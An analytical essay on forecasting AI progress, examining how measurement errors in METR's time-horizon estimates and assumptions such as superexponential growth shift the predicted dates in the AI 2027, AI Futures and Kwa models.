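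Other errors come from choosing whose time to count. METR's professionals are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. Top engineers would be faster still. On the other hand, METR ignores failed attempts, even though a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes more than six. Kwa notes that an ordinary average would raise recorded times by about 25%. The problem also arises outside software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles and concludes that the resulting horizons depend on the human baseline and the kind of task.

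*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The analysis included failed attempts, tasks with very few attempts, and tasks that no human had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as one would expect from the algebra for errors that affect all tasks about equally.

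The largest known differences appear when METR's researchers measure tasks outside software. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, where an AI has to read and operate a screen, are 40 to 100 times lower. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. The table converts the main errors into time, assuming the trend's slope is correct.

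| Source of error | Change in horizon | Shift at a 7-month doubling time | Shift at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of success curve | up to 35% lower | 4 months | 2 months |
| Noise in human times | up to 60% lower | 9 months | 5 months |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 2–4 months | 1–2 months |
| Typical confidence interval | 2-fold either way | 7 months | 4 months |
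| Systematic error in human times | 2.3-fold either way | 8 months | 4 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 40–100 times lower | 37–47 months | 19–24 months |

So a tenfold error is a severe test for software tasks. No individual error that anyone has measured comes close to it, except the upper end of one system's confidence interval.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a similar pattern for a different measure, which compares AI and human success rates at each task length. Horizons on this measure are very sensitive to the human baseline, but using a stronger baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

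### Errors that grow with task length

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones changes the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have assigned harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than its other participants. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy ones, and horizons would have been growing faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

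The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so consistently misjudging their lengths would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa thinks the long-run trend would survive such an error because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

A rough calculation supports Kwa on small errors but not on a tenfold one. Suppose the measured range is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, and the recorded times are correct for the shortest tasks but become steadily less accurate until they are ten times too long for the longest. The true range is then a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings, over the same number of years, so a measured doubling time of 7 months would really be 9.3 months. This would delay every forecast by a third of the remaining wait, whereas a tenfold error that was the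 same for all tasks would delay every forecast by a fixed two years.

The recent trend is more sensitive to measurement error because it covers fewer doublings. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 2.4 doublings in six months. If guesses about the longest tasks had made only the second figure double its true value, the increase would be 1.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be 4.3 months instead of 2.5.

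Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to distinguish a change of slope from an error in one measurement. In January 2026, when the best system had a horizon of about five hours, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. At the long-run rate, going from 5 hours to 12 takes about nine months, but Anthropic released the two systems two and a half months apart. She concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. Yet the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, barely above the previous system's horizon, so this comparison alone could not establish that growth had sped up.

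### Work with slow or unclear feedback

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. This matters because developers improve AI through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, and this works best when a computer can judge success immediately. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that work whose answers are harder to verify might not have sped up in the same way.

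METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results clearly useful. In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is also hard to train for, since it may take months to discover whether the choice was good.

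At such work, a slower rate of improvement would matter much more than a lower level of ability. METR studied other domains and found similar exponential trends at different levels, which is evidence against a large difference in the rate of improvement. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's graph, responded in Transformer that the other benchmarks share its faults. He says that many of their task lengths are also guesses, that the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and that AI companies train their systems heavily for all of them. If Witkin is right, agreement among the benchmarks is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

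*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work with the horizons expected from METR's trend. At 80% success, the expected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. If internal horizons grew at METR's latest rate, a 41-fold increase would take about 19 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implies.

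By Naam's figures, the expected 80% horizon for the best systems of September is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Going from 12 minutes to a month of work takes 9.7 doublings. That would take 2.9 years at METR's latest rate, 5.7 years if horizons double every seven months, and 9.7 years if they double once a year.

The comparison has weaknesses. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated their time horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks. Four months is also a short time to measure growth over. Real work may include tasks that nobody could complete as specified, and if these made up more than a fifth of tasks at every length, even a perfect system would never reach 80% success. Still, a gap of this size on the work that matters for automating AI research is a better reason to doubt METR's dates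 than any known error in its human times.

### Whether every doubling is the same step

The formula for the delay treats the step from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems completed it. They then related difficulty to the time humans take using a spline, which is a flexible curve, whereas METR's model assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of that time.

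The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI, so a slight improvement can double a system's horizon several times. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did, and it changed the horizon estimates most for GPT-4-era systems, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

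This barely affects the overall trend so far. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability directly, after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's graph. But the suite contains no tasks longer than 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with the logarithm of task length beyond that point. If difficulty stays flat between 30 hours and a month, AI could cross that range quickly and a tenfold error would shift the forecast by almost no time, but if difficulty rises steeply, the same error could shift it by far more than two years.

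Gregory Lewis (2026) objects more generally to the vertical axis of such graphs in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that statements about how fast AI is improving require a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. A benchmark can usually show which of two systems is better, but a small rise in its score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

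Under METR's formula, with β at 0.6 (roughly the value for Opus 4.6), a system with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks. If the horizon then quadruples four times, to 256 hours, success on the same tasks rises to 70%, 84%, 92% and 97%. The horizon grows exponentially with no upper limit, the success rate appears to level off because it cannot exceed 100%, and the logarithm of the odds of success rises in a straight line. All three measures describe the same systems, and none is obviously the true measure of ability.

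Exponential growth in time horizons therefore doesn't imply exponential growth in economic value or in the speed of research. Kwa says that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. But the objection does not defeat a forecast about horizons themselves. Whether AI will complete half of some set of month-long software tasks by 2030 has a factual answer, whatever scale is used. If the exponential trend continues, a tenfold error in past measurements changes the expected date by a year or two.

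Past data can't show whether the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's measurements. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If growth slows, a tenfold error will shift the forecast by more than two years. If growth is superexponential, as the AI 2027 timelines model allows, the shift may be much smaller.

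## The AI 2027 timelines model and a million-fold change in its starting point

In April 2025, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. To explain why such an early date was plausible, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended METR's time-horizon trend to the point at which AI could do all of a leading company's programming. Critics soon discovered that, in many of the model's runs, starting from a horizon a million times shorter hardly changed the predicted date. This stability came from the assumed shape of the curve, so it does not show that the forecast is robust.

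### The April 2025 model

The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. A company with one could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for each of its human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The starting point was 15 minutes, METR's 80% time horizon for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work. Eli Lifland's was 10 years, mainly because he thought that METR's tasks left out difficulties of real projects and that METR's human participants were slower than the best engineers. At 2,000 working hours a year, these targets are about 10 and 16 doublings above 15 minutes.

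Lifland and Jurkovic both expected the first doubling to take about 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months it had measured for 2024–2025. Lifland assigned 45% of the model's runs to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, while Jurkovic assigned 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

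The model also added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems than they release. It assumed that progress would speed up as AI began to help with research. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027. He gave more weight to a second method, which estimated separately how long AI would take to overcome obstacles such as large codebases and vague instructions. Its median was December 2028 with his inputs and 2032 with those of three professional forecasters.

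### Why the starting point drops out

Let T be the time the first doubling takes, and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Then n doublings take

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … + T(1 − a)^(n−1) = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, that limit is 45 months. On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite around January 2029, regardless of the starting horizon or the target.

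Ten doublings, enough to reach Jurkovic's target, take 29 months. Starting a million times lower requires 20 more doublings, which add 14 months for a total of 43. Under plain exponential growth, they would add 90 months. Raising the target has the same effect as lowering the start. Lifland's target is about 80 times Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it only 8 months later, compared with 28 months later under exponential growth.

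The table shows how these results depend on a. All times are in months, with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| Reduction per doubling (a) | Ten doublings | Thirty doublings | Delay from a million-fold lower start | Limit for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 135 | 90 | none |
| 1% | 43 | 117 | 74 | 450 |
| 5% | 36 | 71 | 35 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 43 | 14 | 45 |
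| 15% | 24 | 30 | 6 | 30 |

Any value of a above zero makes the horizon infinite on a definite date, but that date can be very distant. If a is 1%, the date is 37 years away, and the curve is almost the same as an exponential over the first ten doublings.

The doubling time matters much more than the horizon. If the first doubling took 9 months instead of 4.5, ten doublings would take 59 months instead of 29. So a twofold error in the doubling time causes about twice the delay of a million-fold error in the starting point.

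Both forecasts here leave out any help that AI gives to research. On the superexponential curve with median inputs, the conclusion that AI will reach Jurkovic's target before 2030 survives an error of any size in the starting horizon. On the exponential curve, AI reaches the target in January 2029, but a tenfold error delays this to April 2030, which is too late for the conclusion to hold.

### The critics' tests and the forecasters' replies

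Peter Johnson, a critic who had the model's code, compared starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and 4 hours, a nearly million-fold difference. He looked only at the superexponential runs and found that their arrival dates barely moved. With Lifland's median inputs, the formula above puts the two cases 11 months apart, compared with 89 months under exponential growth. The model's speed-up from AI-assisted research narrowed the gap further.

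A more extreme test of the whole model started at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times below METR's measurement. The most likely date was still around the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The median moved because more than half of the runs were not superexponential. But if the superexponential 45% have all arrived by some date, only another 5% of runs must arrive by then to bring the median to that date, and these can come from the fastest exponential runs. Johnson objected that an assumption with this much influence appeared only in a table, when readers should have been told about it first.

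The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, made the same point algebraically. Even if the curve started at a nanosecond, it would reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. He also noticed that the original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, so randomly sampling the other inputs could never show how much this number mattered.

Lifland at first defended the results. He thought medians between 2027 and 2035 differed greatly from one another, and that similar early dates were reasonable if growth might be superexponential. He also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow around 2029, which would make 2027 and 2028 the most likely years in any case. Another commenter pointed out that the model gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year even when AI started at 15 nanoseconds. Lifland then agreed that the model was probably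 wrong for very low starting points. He had chosen the strength of the acceleration with current AI in mind, and would have thought such acceleration much less likely if AI had been far less capable.

In May 2025 he revised the model so that superexponential growth became more likely as horizons lengthened, with a 25% chance that it applied from the start. This delayed the time-horizon model's median by five months, and letting the 10% vary between runs delayed it by one month. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research delayed it by 13 months. Altogether, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029.

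Titotal's critique led to a bug being found. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, AI in the model was supposed to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor that rose from 1.1 to 8.5 on the way to a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this alone moved the original median nine months later. All the corrections together moved the median to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The ordinary mistakes about research speed therefore affected the median more than the odd behaviour at low horizons did.

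The forecasters dispute this test in their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025). They argue that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do, so lowering the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. If a is 10%, a start 20 doublings lower would have a first doubling of 37 months, and AI would need about 27 years to return to 15 minutes. The same curve gives a delay of 14 months or 27 years, depending on whether its doubling times are tied to dates or to horizons.

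This is a good answer if the question is how AI would progress from a much lower level of ability, but it doesn't work for a measurement error. If all of METR's horizons were a million times too long, the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months, so a forecaster could not lengthen it without contradicting the data and would have to reconsider the 10% instead. A tenfold error is more realistic. It would delay reaching Jurkovic's target by 5 months with the original doubling time, 19 months with the shifted curve, and 15 months with exponential growth.

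### Whether time horizons should accelerate

The forecasters' main argument is that growth in AI's time horizon must become superexponential at some point, because AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential curve cannot reach in a finite time. They think the change is more likely to be gradual than sudden.

Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this argument only in a footnote in April 2025, and doubted it. METR scores AI on how often it succeeds, and if success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for an AI that outperforms every human. Titotal found an infinite horizon unreasonable because, taken literally, it describes a task that would take a person forever. According to the December reply, a horizon is relative to people, so an infinite one means only that AI succeeds often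 enough at tasks of every length that people can do, and some problems may still be too hard for it.

Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times faster than normal. In the time allowed for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, they would succeed 87% of the time, however long the task. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can easily recognise a correct result. The second assumption is doubtful for long projects with unclear goals, the kind that matter most here.

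Even if the argument is right, it implies only that growth must accelerate at some point, which might be at a horizon of an hour or of ten years. If the acceleration begins at a horizon longer than 1.5 months, AI reaches Jurkovic's target on the same date as it would under exponential growth.

A second argument is that the acceleration should begin at long horizons. Doubling a horizon from one minute to two requires many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Almost every long task uses these skills repeatedly, so a modest improvement in them could extend the horizon a great deal. Lifland suspects, from his own experience of programming, that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months.

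Titotal doubts that this is true of people, and doubts it even more for AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials and worked solutions for short tasks than for year-long ones. He also asks what could cause such rapid progress at long horizons. On the model's median curve, AI goes from doing tasks that require 1,000 years of work to tasks that require 10,000 in about five weeks, and compute, data and staff can't change much in that time. A person keeps learning during a very long project, but current AI would need retraining to do the same.

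The five-week example is far beyond either forecaster's target, so it is little help in predicting when a superhuman coder will arrive. At Jurkovic's target, a doubling takes about seven weeks, which seems possible for a company that releases new systems every couple of months. At Lifland's, it takes three and a half weeks, which is harder to believe unless AI is speeding up the research, an effect the model counts separately.

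The forecasters had also cited the faster growth METR measured since 2024 as evidence. Johnson and titotal both warned of double counting, because AI-assisted research could explain the same acceleration. Titotal added that growth might have shifted to a faster exponential. By December 2025 the forecasters agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and said they relied on the conceptual arguments.

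Later data have not settled whether growth is superexponential or exponential. Ten months after the model's starting date, its superexponential curve gives an 80% horizon of 78 minutes and its exponential curve gives 70. Claude Opus 4.6 came out at that point, but METR's figure for it, about 70 minutes, is far too imprecise to distinguish the two. The curves do not differ by a factor of two until late 2026. Naam's estimate for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, while neither curve exceeds 6 hours by then. If that estimate is accurate, growth was faster than the forecasters' median assumptions, but it could still have been exponential or superexponential.

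The theory also predicts that if AI is improving most at long tasks, its success rate should fall more slowly as tasks get longer, which means a lower β in METR's formula. Lifland said in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that this did not seem to be happening yet. There may be a slight sign of it, since β was about 0.86 in early 2025 and is about 0.6 for Opus 4.6. The earlier figure is implied by horizons being about five times shorter when 80% success was required instead of 50%. But METR changed its tasks in between, and errors in the recorded task times also flatten the curve.

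Lifland has since become more confident that growth accelerates but remains unsure how strongly. In the successor model, he gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling. To check the curve against his intuitions, he estimated the relative difficulty of doublings at different horizons without knowing what his answers would imply for the model. By those estimates, the curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons.

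There is a fairly strong case that progress will eventually accelerate, but only a weak one that each doubling will take 10% less time than the last, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes. The early dates depend on that weaker claim. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in 2025 that without any built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though still more than 10% likely under their other assumptions.

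### Two reasons a forecast may not move

METR's own forecast also changes fairly little with a tenfold error, because years of measurements show horizons doubling at a fairly steady rate. In the AI 2027 model, the starting point is irrelevant because of the assumed shape of the curve, regardless of the data.

Trying an absurd input can often show which kind of stability a model has. Under steady exponential growth, starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 13 years at 4.5 months per doubling. In the superexponential runs, the same change adds at most 16 months to the wait for Jurkovic's target. An AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would be useless, so if a model still predicts that it will automate programming within four years, the prediction is not really based on the starting horizon.

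The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements. One was the forecasters' superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last, and the other accelerated more gently. They fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

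When a model is simple enough, the algebra shows the same thing directly. The limit T/a depends only on the doubling time T and the rate of acceleration a, so those are the inputs that need evidence. Failing these tests doesn't prove the forecast wrong. If the horizon's doubling time really does shrink by 10% at every step, today's exact horizon hardly matters, and a forecaster would be right to ignore errors in it. But the million-fold test doesn't support the early dates, because the forecast would have passed it with any starting horizon.

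## The AI Futures Model and the parameters that move its dates

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The new model describes AI research in much more detail, but it still extends METR's time-horizon trend, and changing the single number that sets how the trend bends can move the model's main date by about twenty years. During 2026 the forecasters looked for evidence that depends less on this number, and in November they moved their forecasts forward to 2027 because of an estimate of how fast one company was progressing.

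### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters first estimate how time horizons grow with effective compute, rather than with calendar time. They then extend that relationship to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder would need, which gives the effective compute required. Finally, the model simulates how quickly the leading company reaches that amount of effective compute.

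By using effective compute, the forecasters can account for slower growth in compute and staff, which would bend METR's trend downwards, and for AI's help with research, which would bend it upwards. The model assumes that AI's share of coding work rises along an S-shaped curve. The forecasters fit this curve to an estimate of today's uplift and to full automation at the required level of effective compute.

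With Lifland's inputs, the median date was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, with a 10% probability of a date by mid-2027 and a 90% probability of one by 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. In a sensitivity analysis, the forecasters found that some inputs affect the results far more than others, and they put sliders for the five most influential on the model's web page.

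### One number and twenty years

One of the 33 parameters, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. At 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute, so growth is exponential. Growth is superexponential below 1 and slower than exponential above it. In his research note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, with the later date coming from a value of 1. Kokotajlo added that the model also allows values above 1, which can make the date arbitrarily late.

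The 2049 date under exponential growth depends on the model's other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, exponential growth gives 2034 or 2035, and one reader who tried it on the website got 2042. Disagreement about the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need probably explains much of the gap between 2049 and Kokotajlo's dates. Lifland's median was about 125 years of human work and Kokotajlo's was 3 years, though Kokotajlo wasn't sure whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

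A simple calculation shows how the two inputs interact. It starts from the 80% horizon of about 70 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 and assumes the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the forecasters' original estimate. It leaves out changes in the growth of compute and any help from AI. Lifland's median is an 8% reduction per doubling.

| Horizon required | Each doubling 8% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 8% longer |
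|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.4 years |
| 3 years of work | 3.7 years | 5.7 years | 9.1 years |
| 125 years of work | 4.4 years | 8.1 years | 16.6 years |

A requirement 125 times higher adds only one year to the wait if doublings get shorter, but nine years if they get longer. Testing one input at a time can miss this, because someone who changed only the requirement and left the growth factor at Lifland's median would conclude that the requirement hardly matters. The full model's dates under exponential growth are later than the middle column implies, probably because compute and staff grow more slowly in the 2030s, when the last doublings occur.

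The doubling time also matters a great deal. Kokotajlo tried exponential growth with horizons doubling about every four months, close to the recent trend, and got 2030 instead of 2034. He thought the recent speed-up was probably not the start of superexponential growth, because progress had also sped up on benchmarks where nobody expects such growth. He thought the more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning since 2024, which they could not keep doing at the same pace.

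Kwa argued that the productivity gains developers were already getting from AI were evidence against the late dates. Kwa assumed that AI made developers 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026 and had automated at most 20% of their work a year earlier. If automation continued along the same S-shaped curve, AI would be doing 95% of AI research by the time its horizon reached 14 years, well short of Lifland's 125. Kwa thought this ruled out dates after about 2045. Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about the current gains or the shape of the curve. Even if Kwa was right, the argument removes only the last few years of a twenty-year range.

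### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle how fast they accelerate, so he built a model that does without them. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency and S′ is the speed at which it improves. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f is 0.5, each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour, and when f is 0.99, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute add to research. β determines how much harder software is to improve as it gets better.

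In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply automation rises.

Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions:

- Horizons do not grow superexponentially. Software efficiency improves fivefold a year at the start, and only faster research can raise that rate.
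- AI never automates all of the research, although f can get as close to 1 as you like.
- More work on automated tasks can't make up for too little work on the others, so the tasks left to people always limit the pace.

The first equation also makes an assumption with the opposite effect, that unlimited compute can produce unlimited progress with a fixed number of researchers. Lifland finds this implausible, and the AI Futures Model does not allow it. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 over the period, too little to affect the results much.

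The median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research depends mostly on β and on 1/v, which Kwa calls the slowness of automation and puts between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from half of the tasks automated to 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), which is about 1,000 if 1/v is 1.5 and 240 million if it is 4.2. In the model, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, because software improves fivefold and compute grows 2.6-fold. At that rate, the two increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years.

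So an uncertainty of more than five orders of magnitude in the compute required produces an uncertainty of about five years in the date. At the same rate, a tenfold error in E, the halfway point, would move the date by only 11 months. But 1/v is an exponent, and if its estimate were ten times too low, the wait from 50% to 99% would be ten times as long. Within Kwa's ranges, 1/v has to be above 3.6 to delay the median to 2036, and a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034. The relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference because both grow quickly.

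By 2035, software efficiency in the model has typically improved by a factor of 10³ to 10⁸, and research output has risen by a factor of 300 to 3,000. The efficiency range spans five orders of magnitude, which is too wide to be useful for predicting how efficient AI will be, but Kwa's main conclusion, that AI will have automated nearly all AI research by then, holds at both ends of the range.

Lifland objected that the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. He thought much of the remaining uncertainty was about whether later tasks would be as easy to automate as early ones. The model can't represent this uncertainty because every run uses the same S-shaped curve. He also couldn't usefully test the model on past data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

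Kwa also concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall, by which he meant that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and companies find no new way to turn resources into better performance. Many people who expect later dates have something like this wall in mind, so the agreement between models is not an argument against their view.

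### Uplift and revenue as new anchors

The first revision in 2026 came from new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut the doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. By the arithmetic of the table above, in which each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, cutting the doubling time by about a quarter brings the date forward by about 12 months, while cutting the required horizon by a factor of three brings it forward by only 2 or 3 months.

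By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had decided that time horizons alone were not enough to estimate the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would do, and that people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be. They added two other ways of making the estimate, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue.

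Uplift was their favourite, and they illustrated it with a three-input model. The model assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled the speed of coding, that the extra speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

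The estimate of current uplift was very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. In the three-input model, an uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027. The increase in speed is 75 times larger in the survey than in the lower bound (3 versus 0.04), but the dates are only two years and seven months apart.

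Redwood Research had already questioned the Anthropic figure. Taken literally, it means that every technical employee does four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, which *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges very unlikely. But the doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor. The speedup reported in the surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed had doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually capable model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. If the true doubling time were 10 months, the date would be early 2030, so a twofold error in the doubling time moves the date nearly as much as a 25-fold error in the extra speed.

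Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it is hard to know what level of revenue implies full automation of coding. In December, the AI Futures Project calculated that the leading companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It would reach a threshold of $10 trillion about 20 months earlier.

All three methods gave quite similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. This agreement suggests that the 2049 date at one setting of the growth factor came partly from relying on time horizons. But the methods estimate only how much effective compute is needed. The rest of the model is the same in each case, so the dates could agree even if the model is wrong about how quickly compute or research will grow. The August medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo,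 January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

### METR's estimate and the move to 2027

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their main conclusion: Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

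Five days after METR published this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would no longer need human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

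They converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then kept only the runs that matched that speed-up, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

### How much depends on one estimate

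The estimate of Anthropic's pace comes mainly from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

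These differences are much less than a factor of ten, but they matter because they are differences in the rate of progress. They matter even more because they imply larger differences in how much researchers' labour has sped up. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall progress comes from better software and more training compute, so software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in software.

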